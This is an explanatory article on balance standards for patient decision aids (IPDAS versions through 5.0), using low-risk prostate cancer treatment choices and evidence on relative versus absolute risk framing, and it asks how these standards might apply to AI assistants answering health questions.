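# Balanced-presentation standards in patient decision aids as a template for AI assistants

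## What is a patient decision aid, and what does "balanced" mean?

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, website or video for someone facing a health decision with more than one reasonable answer. It sets out the benefits and harms of each option and helps the reader work out which of these matter most to them. Since 2003, the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, a volunteer group of researchers, clinicians and others, has drawn up quality criteria for such aids. Volk, Lewis and colleagues published the latest set, *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, in June 2026. A central idea in the standards is balance, which means that an aid should not push the reader towards one option. People can now put the same medical questions to an AI assistant, a general conversational system built on a large language model, and the IPDAS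 standards are one possible template for how it should answer.

### One decision, several reasonable answers

A man with low-risk prostate cancer has a tumour that grows very slowly or not at all. He can have the prostate removed, have radiotherapy, or choose active surveillance, in which doctors check the cancer regularly and treat it only if it grows. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, IQWiG (2026), in *Low-risk prostate cancer*, an eight-page decision aid, gives these figures for the main options:

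| Per 100 men | Active surveillance | External radiotherapy | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die of prostate cancer within 15 years | about 3 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Develop metastases (spread to other parts of the body) within 15 years | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Need incontinence pads long term | no risk during surveillance | about 2 | about 15 |
| Have erection problems in the first months | no risk during surveillance | 35, about half of them lastingly | 45, usually for good |
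| Have involuntary bowel movements | no risk during surveillance | about 4 | no risk |

Neither option is better on every outcome. Surgery prevents metastases in about 3 men in 100, but it leaves about 15 wearing pads for incontinence and many more with erection problems. According to IQWiG's 2022 article on the same choice, German medical societies recommend that men under surveillance have a blood test every three to six months for the first two years and three biopsies in the first three years, and some men find it hard to live with knowing that the cancer is still there. A man who wants the cancer out of his body despite almost any side effect will choose surgery, while one who dreads incontinence more than a small added risk of metastases will choose surveillance. Both choices are reasonable, and researchers call this a preference-sensitive decision because the evidence leaves more than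 one option open and the best one depends on how the person weighs the outcomes.

The best evidence on this choice is the British ProtecT trial, which randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported that after a median of 15 years, 45 men (2.7%) had died of prostate cancer, with no significant difference between the groups. Metastases were about twice as common under monitoring (9.4%) as after surgery (4.7%) or radiotherapy (5.0%). More than a third of the men had intermediate- or high-risk disease, so these rates do not apply directly to low-risk men. Surveillance has also changed since the trial. The review *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* points out that doctors in the trial relied mainly on blood tests and lacked today's MRI-based assessment.

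In the study *Patient and Context Factors in the Adoption of Active Surveillance*, 852 men with low-risk cancer read a leaflet on the options and discussed them at length with specialists. About 83% chose surveillance, 13% surgery, and 4% radiotherapy or another treatment. But across 18 urology units, the share choosing surveillance ranged from 38% to 100%. Some of that spread may be chance, since the units enrolled very different numbers of men. Still, it seems unlikely that patients' values alone differed so much between hospitals, and the obvious other explanation is the clinics' own habits.

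### What an aid contains, and what it leaves out

Decision aids are part of shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient decide together, using the best available evidence and the patient's preferences. Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (2013) stress in *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* that an aid does not advise people to choose one option over another or replace the consultation.

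According to *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021), a patient decision aid at a minimum describes the health problem, states the decision to be made, informs readers about the options with their benefits and harms, and helps them clarify which benefits and harms matter most to them. Numerical probabilities, patients' stories and step-by-step guidance are optional.

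Values clarification is the part of a decision aid that deals with what matters most to the patient. Van Til, Peay and Osman (2026), in *A systematic review of quantitative health preference methods to support value clarification*, describe its purpose as helping patients judge how desirable the options are to them. In IQWiG's simple version, the reader marks and ranks five statements, including that he wants to be as sure as possible the cancer is gone, that he can live with knowing it is there, and that he would like to avoid surgery. He then notes what he likes and dislikes about each treatment and rates from 0 to 10 how close he is to a decision.

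A leaflet that makes a recommendation may contain many of the same facts as a decision aid, but its purpose is to get the reader to do something, such as attend a screening appointment. A clinical guideline tells clinicians what to do for a given class of patient. The charity Prostate Cancer UK's adaptation of the English guideline keeps the usual wording, "Offer" and "Do not offer".

The English case also shows that whether a decision is treated as preference-sensitive can change. NICE's *Update information*, a change log from the institute that writes England's guidelines, records that in May 2019 surveillance became an equal choice alongside surgery and radiotherapy for low-risk cancer. Under a later amendment, clinicians are to offer surveillance to the lowest-risk group. So England has something close to a default for a decision that IQWiG presents as a personal choice. Classifying a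 decision as preference-sensitive is a judgement about the evidence, and competent bodies can differ on it.

### What aids achieve on average

The largest body of evidence is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 different decisions. One outcome needs a word of explanation. Decisional conflict is a person's uncertainty about which option to take, including the sense of knowing too little or of being unclear about one's own values. Trials measure it by questionnaire, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and lower is better. Compared with usual care, people who used an aid

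- scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge (107 trials);
- were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks (25 trials);
- had decisional conflict scores 10 points lower for feeling uninformed (58 trials) and 8 points lower for unclear values (55 trials);
- were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values (21 trials).

They were also less likely to leave the decision to the clinician, but there was no difference in how much they regretted their choices. Consultations were a minute and a half longer when the clinician used the aid.

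The reviewers have high certainty about the first three effects but only moderate certainty about the last. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a plain-language summary, attributes the lower certainty to the small number of trials that reported on it. Only 21 of 209 trials contributed to the estimate, even though the purpose of the aids is to help people make choices that fit their values. The two ratios also don't show the absolute change. A ratio of 1.75 could describe a rise from 4 people in 100 to 7, or from 40 to 70.

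The comparison group is a bigger limitation for the question of balance. "Usual care" ranged from general information to nothing at all, so the pooled results show that aids work better than what patients otherwise get, but not how much of the gain comes from balance. A slanted leaflet with the same facts might raise knowledge scores just as much.

### Two definitions of balance

Balance matters because decision aids can change what people choose. Stacey and Volk recall that by 2003 there was evidence that patients had fewer hysterectomies and fewer operations for herniated discs when they knew about the non-surgical options. Researchers welcomed this change where the aid was unbiased and the change reduced unexplained variation in practice. But aids could also be used to steer people, and one reason for having standards was the worry that developers would produce biased aids.

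The first IPDAS background document, from 2005, had a chapter on balance but did not explicitly define it. In *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013) set out to define it. They found 40 relevant articles, only 12 of which defined the term, and merged the results. They defined balance as the "complete and unbiased presentation of the relevant options" and of the information about them, in content and in format, in a way that lets people "process this information without bias".

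Martin, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids*, revised this definition after reviewing 64 articles. They define balanced presentation as "objective, complete, salient, transparent, evidence-informed, and unbiased". The definition covers pictures as well as text, and the condition as well as the options. The presentation must not favour one option over another, and it should help people focus on the important elements. The last point is a useful addition because the most important number can still be hard to find in a complete document.

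A complete decision aid covers all the relevant options and describes the risks, benefits, uncertainties, procedures and consequences of each. There is disagreement about whether doing nothing should always be one of those options. Abhyankar and colleagues accept that it would sometimes be odd to offer it as a reasonable option, and suggest that an aid can describe its consequences without doing so. A complete aid also reports gaps in the evidence. For example, IQWiG also covers internal radiotherapy, which uses implanted radioactive seeds, and states that there are no reliable data on deaths.

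Even when a decision aid includes every option, its developers have to decide what to count. IQWiG's table puts the risk of erection problems at zero during surveillance and 45 in 100 after surgery. IQWiG adds that later treatment can cause them, but gives no figure for how many men go on to have treatment. NICE, in a table for clinicians to use in discussion, reports moderate or severe problems after six years in 40 of 100 men offered surveillance and 50 of 100 offered surgery. NICE counts all such problems among the men offered each option, whatever the cause and whatever treatment followed, while IQWiG counts problems caused by the treatment itself. (In ProtecT, 61% of the men assigned to monitoring had gone on to surgery or radiotherapy by the end of follow-up.) Both approaches are defensible, but surveillance looks far better than surgery on this point in IQWiG's table and only somewhat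 better in NICE's.

The 2013 account defines neutrality as giving equal weight to positive and negative information and passing no value judgement on it. A neutral aid can still show that one option is better. If one treatment is better on nearly every outcome, an honest table will show that, and padding out the weaker option to make the two look equal would mislead the reader. The 2021 wording requires aids to be "evidence-informed" and not to favour an option, and these requirements conflict when the evidence itself favours one. The sensible reading is that the presentation must not favour an option more than the facts do.

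Format covers the layout (side by side or one option after another, graphs or text) and the way of expressing chances. For example, surgery lowers the number of men with metastases from 7 to 4 in 100. A leaflet could accurately call that a 43% reduction, but many readers would picture a difference much larger than three men in 100.

### Why format has such an effect

Abhyankar and colleagues explain this with a standard distinction from psychology between systematic and heuristic thinking. Systematic thinking, which is slow and tiring, means judging how likely and how desirable every consequence of every option is, then trading them off. Heuristic thinking relies on mental shortcuts, such as looking at only part of the information, taking the first option that seems good enough, or following a cue in how the page presents things. People lean towards shortcuts when a decision involves uncertainty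 or painful trade-offs, as most decisions with an aid do. Presentation cues then influence choices that should rest on the facts. People also tend to overlook missing information, so omitting a harm makes an option look better even if everything on the page is true.

Patient decision aids can't avoid cues altogether, because every number has to appear in some frame and every list has to start with something, so balance is a matter of degree. It also depends partly on readers, since both definitions include the effect on how people process the information, and nobody can establish that effect by inspecting the document. Most researchers have asked users whether an aid seemed balanced, which doesn't show whether it biased them. Martin and colleagues recommend experiments that test for cognitive bias directly.

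Including the reader's thinking in the definition raises a harder dispute, because patients bring misconceptions and clinicians bring habits. Some ethicists argue that developers may counter a known bias, for instance by putting a neglected option first, so that the patient ends up with a balanced view. Opponents reply that developers should keep the main content even and address misconceptions in a separate section. The second position is easier to enforce, because a developer who may slant an aid for good reasons can also slant it for bad ones. When Abhyankar and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question whether evenly presented content is enough to correct a bias the reader already had.

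### A document and an assistant

The last page of IQWiG's aid lists its publisher and date, January 2026. Every man who reads that edition sees the same table, and a reviewer who finds a fault can point to the line containing it.

An AI assistant has no such page to inspect because it generates each answer on request. The answer varies with the wording of the question. A man who asks how soon he should have surgery may read mostly about surgery, while one who asks whether he needs treatment at all may read about surveillance first. Even the same question can produce different text on a second try. There is no edition to cite and no named author who chose the figures, and the developer can replace the underlying model between conversations. To judge whether an assistant is balanced, a reviewer would have to read many answers to many versions of a question. Even then, completeness depends on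 the user, who may stop after the first reply and miss an option that would have come up in the third.

An assistant can also ask the man what he is most afraid of and explain the options with that in mind, whereas with the leaflet he fills in a ranking table on his own. But putting some outcomes first in a tailored answer also cues him to give them more weight.

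## What do the International Patient Decision Aid Standards require?

The IPDAS criteria were written for fixed documents. In 1999 academic institutions had produced about 15 decision aids, and by 2006 there were more than 500 (Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues, 2006, *Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids*). Some cited no evidence, and others presented the options in a biased way. Researchers at a conference on shared decision making in Swansea, Wales, founded the IPDAS Collaboration in September 2003 so that patients, clinicians and health systems could tell good aids from bad ones.

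### The 2006 checklist

Trials had shown that decision aids worked as a whole, but there was little evidence on which components made them effective. The founders therefore decided to show a large group of people what evidence there was and let them vote.

Twelve panels, with 50 experts in total, wrote background reports on 12 areas of quality, such as presenting probabilities, balancing the options and disclosing conflicts of interest. The organisers drafted 80 criteria from these reports and put them through a Delphi process, in which participants rate a list of proposals separately, see a summary of how everyone else rated them, and then rate the list again. Participants read a short account of the evidence in each area and scored each criterion from 1 (not important) to 9 (very important). Of 212 people invited, 122 voted in the first round and 104 of those voted again in the second.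 The organisers added three criteria before the second round in response to voters' comments.

The voters came from four groups, but 77 of the 122 were researchers and only 10 were health practitioners. A simple median would have reflected mainly the researchers' views. The organisers instead calculated what they called an equimedian. For each rating *x*, they took the share of each group that had given *x* or less, and averaged the four shares with equal weight:

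F(x) = ¼ [F_patients(x) + F_practitioners(x) + F_policy makers(x) + F_researchers(x)]

The equimedian is a median that gives each group of voters equal weight, so in the first round one practitioner counted for as much as nearly eight researchers. A criterion stayed in if its equimedian was 7 or higher and the voters did not disagree. They counted as disagreeing if at least 30% of ratings were between 1 and 3 and at least 30% were between 7 and 9.

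Seventy-four of the 83 criteria passed, including all three on balance and all five on conflicts of interest. Two that failed would have required developers to explain how they calculated their probabilities and how they derived them for subgroups of patients. The IPDAS Collaboration's *Resources* page explains that the published checklist has only 64 items because the organisers merged some criteria, such as identical ones for patients and practitioners.

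The vote showed that informed people thought these features important, but not that each one improves decisions, and critics have since complained that the standards go further than the evidence supports. Elwyn and colleagues acknowledged that some voters may have favoured decision aids from the start, although the researchers, who had the most obvious stake, generally gave lower ratings than the other groups. They also acknowledged that they had asked only about importance, not whether anyone could measure a criterion or afford to meet it.

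### A score out of 100

A yes-or-no checklist can record whether an aid mentions harms, but not how well. Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues (2009) turned the checklist into a scoring instrument, IPDASi, with 47 items in 10 dimensions, in *Assessing the Quality of Decision Support Technologies*. Trained raters mark each item from 1 (the aid totally fails to address the issue) to 4 (it addresses the issue clearly and comprehensively), with no neutral midpoint.

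To test the instrument, eight raters scored 30 aids, with one rater in Britain and one in North America scoring each aid. The researchers adjusted the results for harsh or lenient raters. Overall scores ran from 33 to 82 out of 100, and agreement between raters on this score was 0.80, where 1 would be perfect. The margin of error on a single aid was about 7 points either way, so the instrument could separate good aids from poor ones but not rank aids with similar scores. Aids on prostate cancer treatment, for example, scored between 43 and 66.

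Balance became less visible in this version, which put the balance items in a dimension called "information". The main overall score is the average of the dimension averages. An aid about treatment has nine dimensions, and the information dimension has eight items, so each of those items makes up one seventy-second of the total. An aid with the lowest possible mark for comparing its options fairly would lose at most 1.4 points out of 100. The single item on plain language counts eight times as much. This average is useful to a developer who wants feedback, but it lets a slanted aid score well.

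### Which omissions are dangerous?

By the early 2010s, several health systems wanted to certify decision aids and needed a pass mark to do so. In *Toward Minimum Standards for Certifying Patient Decision Aids* (2014), Joseph-Williams, Newcombe and colleagues asked voters whether leaving out each IPDASi item would create a risk of harmful bias in the patient's decision, rather than, as before, how important the item was. The first round had 101 voters and the second had 87. A panel of 11 experts then weighed the votes alongside the voters' comments, the 2006 ratings and advice from four trained raters.

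The result was a list of 44 items in three tiers. Six qualifying criteria determined whether something was a decision aid. Ten certification criteria, four of them only for aids about screening tests, covered the omissions that carried a high risk of harmful bias. The other 28 were quality criteria, which were desirable. According to Volk and colleagues' 2013 history of the collaboration, an aid had to meet every qualifying criterion and score at least 3 out of 4 on every certification criterion, while the quality criteria had no minimum score. An aid could therefore no longer make up for one-sided content with high scores elsewhere.

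Elwyn, Stacey and colleagues, in *The IPDAS Story 2003-2013*, list the six certification criteria that applied to every aid:

- equal detail on the positive and negative features of the options
- citations to the evidence
- a production or publication date
- an update policy
- information about the uncertainty around probabilities
- the source of the money used for development

All six items in the probabilities dimension, which covers how an aid expresses chances, were in the lowest tier. Version 5.0 follows the same pattern.

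Joseph-Williams and colleagues stressed that the 2013 standards rate how developers made an aid and how it supports a decision, not whether its clinical content is right. Someone else has to check that content, because a leaflet that gave the wrong figure for incontinence after surgery could have met every standard, provided it cited a source.

### Version 5.0

The 2013 tiers stayed in force for more than a decade. In 2021 the collaboration published 13 new reviews of the evidence, and the proposals for the next version came from these and the Cochrane review of 209 trials. Voting closed on 15 March 2024, according to the IPDAS Collaboration's *What's New* page. The 202 participants came from 26 countries and again voted in two rounds.

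Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) report in the policy brief *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* that a change could be accepted only if at least 66% of each of the four voter groups agreed that it was important. To count as essential, a criterion also needed 66% agreement that it reduced the risk of harmful bias. This rule is stricter than the equimedian used in 2006, under which three enthusiastic groups could in principle outvote a fourth. Under the 66% rule, any one group could block a proposal.

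The final version, which Volk and colleagues published in June 2026, has seven qualifying, ten essential and 54 enhancing criteria. "Essential" replaces "certification" and "enhancing" replaces "quality", but the tiers work in much the same way.

Six of the qualifying criteria require an aid to cover the condition, the decision, the options, their benefits and their harms, and to identify its audience, which is a new requirement. The options must include "wait and see" where relevant. The seventh criterion requires the aid either to ask patients which features matter most to them or to describe what it is like to live with the consequences. A tool can therefore be a decision aid under IPDAS without asking readers about their values, as long as it describes what it is like to live with a consequence such as incontinence. A full values clarification exercise is only an enhancing criterion.

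Three of the ten essential criteria apply only to decision aids about screening. These aids must explain what the test is meant to measure, the next steps after a positive or negative result, and what happens when a test finds something that would never have caused problems. The table covers the criteria on balance, probabilities, evidence and funding. It follows the list that Stacey and colleagues gave in March 2025, but the June 2026 article is the definitive text.

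| Subject | What the aid does | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Lists the options, including "wait and see" if relevant | Qualifying |
| | Describes the benefits of the options | Qualifying |
| | Describes the harms of the options | Qualifying |
| | Shows positive and negative features in a balanced manner | Essential |
| | Lets readers compare benefits and harms side by side | Enhancing |
| | Describes the course of the condition if the patient chooses no option | Enhancing |
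| | Gives the essential content and explains where to find more | Enhancing |
| | Describes how evaluation showed that undecided patients found it balanced | Enhancing |
| | Screening: gives the chances of finding disease with and without the test | Enhancing |
| | Screening: gives the chances of true and false results, positive and negative | Enhancing |
| Probabilities | Gives the chances of good and bad outcomes, if reliable estimates exist | Enhancing |
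| | Uses both positive and negative frames, such as survival and death | Enhancing |
| | Generally uses numbers in place of words | Enhancing |
| | Gives event rates for a defined group over a stated time | Enhancing |
| | Compares options with a common denominator | Enhancing |
| | Uses the same scale in every diagram that compares options | Enhancing |
| | Uses the same time frame for all options and outcomes | Enhancing |
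| | Describes the uncertainty around the probabilities | Enhancing |
| | Uses graphics that show both the people affected and the whole group | Enhancing |
| | Sets the chances beside other risks, such as dying of any cause | Enhancing |
| | Uses risk formats that developers tested with the people at risk | Enhancing |
| Evidence | Rests on the best available evidence, applicable to its users where possible | Essential |
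| | Gives complete citations | Essential |
| | Gives a production or publication date | Essential |
| | Gives an update policy, if need be in a supporting document | Essential |
| | Shows which section relies on which citation | Enhancing |
| | Reports the source of any personalised risk estimates | Enhancing |
| | Describes how its makers searched for, appraised and combined the research | Enhancing |
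| | Describes the quality of the research | Enhancing |
| Funding and interests | States clearly where the development money came from | Essential |
| | Reports that no development money came from a source with a stake in the choice | Enhancing |
| | Reports that no author has a stake in the choice | Enhancing |
| | Reports that no author's institution has a stake in the choice | Enhancing |
| | Gives the authors' credentials | Enhancing |
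| | States clearly who paid for copying and distribution | Enhancing |

### What an aid can leave out and still pass

Every criterion on probabilities is in the enhancing tier, including the basic one of giving any probabilities at all. A prostate cancer leaflet could meet the qualifying and essential criteria with no numbers or side-by-side comparison, even if its sponsor profits from one of the options. Such a leaflet might describe surveillance, radiotherapy and surgery on separate pages, saying that surgery "often" leads to erection problems and that surveillance carries "a somewhat higher" risk of the cancer spreading. It would ask the reader what matters most to him and include citations, a date, an update policy and a note on how patients helped to design it. It would also state, in small but legible type, that a maker of surgical robots paid for its development. To meet the criteria,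 it would need raters to accept the wording as even-handed, the funding statement as clear and the evidence as the best available.

The tiers are defensible, though, because the essential tier is meant to be a minimum for every health decision, and some decisions lack reliable figures. Requiring every aid to give event rates would exclude aids for the choices with the thinnest evidence. Banning funding from parties with a stake in the decision might also leave some topics with no aid at all. But the most concrete presentation rules, which an outsider could easily check, are therefore optional, while the essential rule on balance is general and calls for judgement.

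The standards also address relative risk indirectly, since none of the criteria reviewed here mentions relative or absolute risk by name. An absolute risk is the chance that something happens to people in a defined group over a stated time, such as metastases in 7 of 100 men within 15 years. A relative risk is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another, so it doesn't show how common the event is. The criterion on event rates favors absolute risk, because "7 in 100 men over 15 years" meets it and "a 43% reduction" does not. An aid that gives the event rates can also include the relative figure, since none of the criteria prohibits it.

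Mismatched framing, in which an aid gives benefits and harms in different formats, is the most misleading combination. For example, a leaflet might give the benefit of surgery as "43% fewer metastases" and the harm as "15 in 100 men need pads". It would fail the event-rate criterion for its benefit and probably the common-denominator criterion, both of which are enhancing criteria. Whether it would also fail an essential criterion depends on whether the rater thinks "balanced manner" covers the choice of statistic. It should fail under either definition of balance that IPDAS researchers have published, since both cover format as well as content. But a rater who checks only that the leaflet discusses benefits and harms at similar length could pass it.

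### What changed between 2013 and 2026

The wording on balance has become broader. The 2013 criterion asked for equal detail on positive and negative features. In 5.0 the features must appear in a balanced manner, and the brief gives "neutral, unbiased, non-directive, complete" as examples. This is an improvement in principle, because an option with one benefit and six harms should not get equal space for each side, and two passages of the same length can still differ in tone. But raters could more or less measure equal detail, and they can't do that with neutrality. In *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health*, a scan of 51 aids, 96% met the balance criterion and only 67% had an update policy. Nearly all of those aids may have been balanced, or a broad criterion may be easy to pass.

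Version 5.0 moved the criterion on uncertainty down a tier. In 2013, an aid that gave "3 in 100" without indicating how firm the figure was could not reach the certification standard, but under 5.0 it can meet every essential criterion. The brief doesn't explain the change. Under the voting rule, the criterion could have missed the essential tier because too few voters linked its absence to harmful bias, even if most thought it important. Oddly, an aid must now rest on the best available evidence but need not describe how good that evidence is. If that evidence is one small trial, an aid can rely on it and cite it without telling readers how little evidence supports the number.

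The new evidence criterion is also harder to rate. Anyone can see whether a leaflet has citations and a date, but a rater has to know the research or look it up to judge whether the leaflet uses the best available evidence. This brings the standards closer to assessing clinical content, which the 2013 version set aside. The other new essential criterion requires developers to describe how potential users took part in designing or refining the aid, which is easier to check.

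Voters approved removing one criterion, that patients should be able to choose whether to see probabilities as words, numbers or diagrams. In 2006 it was one of only five criteria that some voter groups rated above the threshold for inclusion and others rated below it. Its removal is consistent with the rest of the list, which favours numbers over words and also favours graphics that show the whole group. A reader who can switch to words alone may see neither the numbers nor the graphics.

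Three proposals failed: an expiry date, gender-neutral terms, and evaluative labels, which tell the reader whether a figure is good or bad. Seventeen new enhancing criteria passed. Many concern how developers work, such as whether they watched people using the aid and whether they involved disadvantaged groups.

None of the criteria in the brief mentions AI. The closest is one of the 17 additions, which is also an enhancing criterion. Under it, an aid that adjusts its risk estimates or options to the individual should report where the personalised figures come from.

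## How does the choice between absolute and relative risk change judgement?

Because event rates are optional under IPDAS 5.0, developers may describe a treatment's effect only as a percentage reduction. Experiments over more than three decades show that people who see this format tend to perceive a larger benefit and be more willing to accept the treatment, even though the underlying result is the same.

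### Five ways to describe one drug

In an invented example, 4 of 100 people who go without a drug have a stroke within five years and 1 has a serious bleed. Of 100 people who take it, 3 have a stroke and 2 have a serious bleed. In the table, R₀ is the risk without the drug (the baseline risk) and R₁ is the risk with it.

| Measure | Formula | Stroke | Serious bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk, without and with the drug | R₀ and R₁ | 4 in 100 and 3 in 100 | 1 in 100 and 2 in 100 |
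| Relative risk | R₁ / R₀ | 0.75 | 2 |
| Absolute risk reduction (or increase) | R₀ − R₁ (or R₁ − R₀) | 1 fewer per 100 | 1 more per 100 |
| Relative risk reduction (or increase) | (R₀ − R₁) / R₀ (or (R₁ − R₀) / R₀) | 25% fewer | 100% more |
| Number needed to treat (or to harm) | 1 / absolute difference | 100 | 100 |

The number needed to treat (NNT) is the number of people who have to take the drug for one of them to avoid the event. Here, treating 100 people for five years prevents one stroke and causes one extra bleed.

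In absolute terms, the benefit and the harm are the same size, with 1 fewer stroke and 1 more bleed per 100 people. In relative terms, the harm looks four times as large because bleeding was rarer to begin with. A leaflet that gives both effects as relative percentages is therefore consistent but still lopsided, since relative figures magnify whichever outcome has the lower baseline. Mismatched framing, such as "25% fewer strokes" beside "1 more bleed per 100", makes the benefit look larger instead, and it does appear in print.

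The absolute reduction equals the baseline risk multiplied by the relative reduction, here 4 in 100 × 25% = 1 in 100. *Basic statistics for clinicians*, a tutorial for doctors, therefore describes the absolute reduction and the NNT as reflecting both quantities. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives an example from breast screening, where a 25% lower risk of dying from breast cancer amounts to one fewer death among 1,000 women. The relative reduction is the same as for the invented stroke drug, but the absolute reduction is a tenth of the size.

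### Patients and doctors given the same result

In an early experiment published in 1993, researchers asked 470 patients at a rural hospital clinic to choose between two drugs for a serious imaginary disease. The drugs worked equally well, but the researchers described one drug's benefit in relative terms and the other's in absolute terms. About 57% of the patients chose the drug with the relative figure and 15% the one with the absolute figure. Only 16% said they had no preference, the answer that fitted the numbers. The pattern held across a wide range of ages and education levels.

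Follow-up questions suggested that this happened because the patients ignored how likely the disease outcome was in the first place and reasoned as if it were certain. Someone reasoning this way would take "25% fewer strokes" to mean that 25 people in every 100 are spared a stroke, when the true number is one.

Medical training does not seem to prevent the framing of risks from biasing judgement. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes a survey mailed to all 1,431 doctors in Geneva and to 1,121 recently hospitalised patients. A little over half of the doctors and about two-thirds of the patients replied. They read about an imaginary trial in which 4% of patients died on a new drug and 6% on an old one. Respondents saw either these death rates, the survival rates of 96% and 94%, only the relative reduction in deaths, or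 all three. The format biased doctors and patients to a similar degree.

It is less obvious which format served the respondents best. According to I.M. Matters, the most accurate decisions came from the full set of figures. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, scored the same experiment by whether people could pick out the better drug, and the relative reduction alone did best. The two accounts seem to differ over what accuracy means. A 33% reduction makes it very clear that the new drug is better, but doesn't show that the advantage is two fewer deaths per 100 patients.

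### Understanding, perceived benefit and willingness to be treated

Reviewers have pooled experiments like these and looked separately at whether people understand a figure, how large they think the benefit is, and whether they would accept the treatment. The main source is a 2011 review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, which Cochrane summarises in *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*. The review covers 35 studies and 83 comparisons. The table gives standardised mean differences, which express the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. A positive number means scores were higher with the first format, and the brackets hold the 95% confidence interval.

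| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative and absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction and NNT | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction and NNT | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

A difference of 0.66 is substantial. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who sees the relative figure is more inclined towards the treatment than about three-quarters of those who see the absolute one. On average, the two groups understood their figures about equally well, although the interval is wide enough to allow a real difference in either direction. A developer who tests a leaflet only for comprehension could therefore miss the effect on readers' inclination towards the treatment.

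The format can also change how large a benefit seems without changing how willing people are to be treated. People thought a benefit was clearly larger when they saw it as an absolute risk reduction than when they saw it as a number needed to treat (NNT), but they were no more willing to take the treatment.

The Cochrane reviewers found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers. They rated the evidence as moderate quality, partly because the studies measured stand-ins for real decisions and none of the comparisons looked at what people actually did. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review of 40 studies, likewise found that people favoured active treatment when they saw relative reductions. Framing effects in general were weaker, though still present, in its better studies and in those that examined actual decisions. The figure of 0.66 may therefore overstate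 the effect in a clinic, where a patient can ask questions and has more at stake than in a questionnaire.

### What the newer reviews changed

A later project, Making Numbers Meaningful, reviewed 316 papers on how lay people respond to health probabilities in different formats. It sorted the findings by what readers had to do with the numbers and by what the researchers measured. Each "finding" was one comparison of formats on one outcome in one study.

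The new evidence on willingness to act agrees with the old. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues report that 14 of 17 findings showed stronger intentions when people saw a relative reduction, and the other three showed no significant effect. They grade this evidence as strong, and give the same grade to the evidence on perceived benefit, which comes from only two findings. The grade reflects how credible and consistent the findings are, not the size of the effect.

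Results on understanding are more mixed, and the type of question accounts for much of the disagreement. An earlier review, *Evidence-based risk communication*, concluded that absolute reductions were better than relative ones for accuracy. In Part 1, Benda and colleagues found weak evidence that a relative figure helps people identify which of several treatments works best, and equally weak evidence that a pair of absolute risks helps them work out the difference. Both findings make sense, because a reader given one percentage for each drug only has to pick the bigger number, but can't get from "25% fewer" to "1 fewer per 100" without the baseline risk.

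The clearest change to older advice concerns the number needed to treat (NNT). Some commentators had expected patients to find it easier than other measures because it describes people rather than proportions. *A randomized comparison of patients' understanding of number needed to treat* (2003) tested this with more than 350 patients at a university clinic, who saw the NNT, the absolute risk reduction, the relative risk reduction or all three. Patients who saw only the relative reduction were best at choosing the more effective treatment. Those who saw the NNT, alone or with the other measures, gave fewer correct answers when they had to calculate. Another drawback of the NNT is that a better drug has a smaller number.

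"1 in X" formats have a similar drawback. The invented drug lowers the risk of stroke from 1 in 25 to about 1 in 33, and a hurried reader could mistake the second for the higher risk. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) reports that this format makes it harder to tell which of two risks is larger and makes a single risk seem higher than the equivalent percentage does.

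Advice to use "natural frequencies" also needs narrowing. Natural frequencies follow one group of people through several steps, for example from 1,000 women screened, to those who have cancer, to those with cancer who test positive. The Cochrane reviewers found that people understood them better than percentages, but only in studies of diagnostic or screening tests. This result does not carry over to plain rates such as "3 in 100 people have a stroke".

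IPDAS's own 2013 review of this research, *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, started from the view that including numbers seemed to help patients but that many questions remained about how to present them. For the 2021 update, nine specialists from five countries wrote *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues) and a companion article on more advanced problems. Together, the two articles made 35 recommendations.

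Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, checked all 35 recommendations against the Making Numbers Meaningful findings and found no contradictions. The findings strongly supported using consistent denominators, using graphics that show the whole group (such as icon arrays), and avoiding relative risks, "1 in X" formats and words in place of numbers. Support was weaker for other recommendations, including those on comparing a risk with other risks. The check was not fully independent, because Zikmund-Fisher also co-wrote the 2021 IPDAS article.

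Both groups reject a single best format. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker argue that the choice depends on the communicator's goal, because the format that most increases people's intention to act can be worse for simple calculations. The persuasive effect of relative figures is a reason to use them in a campaign to raise vaccine uptake and to avoid them in a decision aid, which is supposed to leave the choice open.

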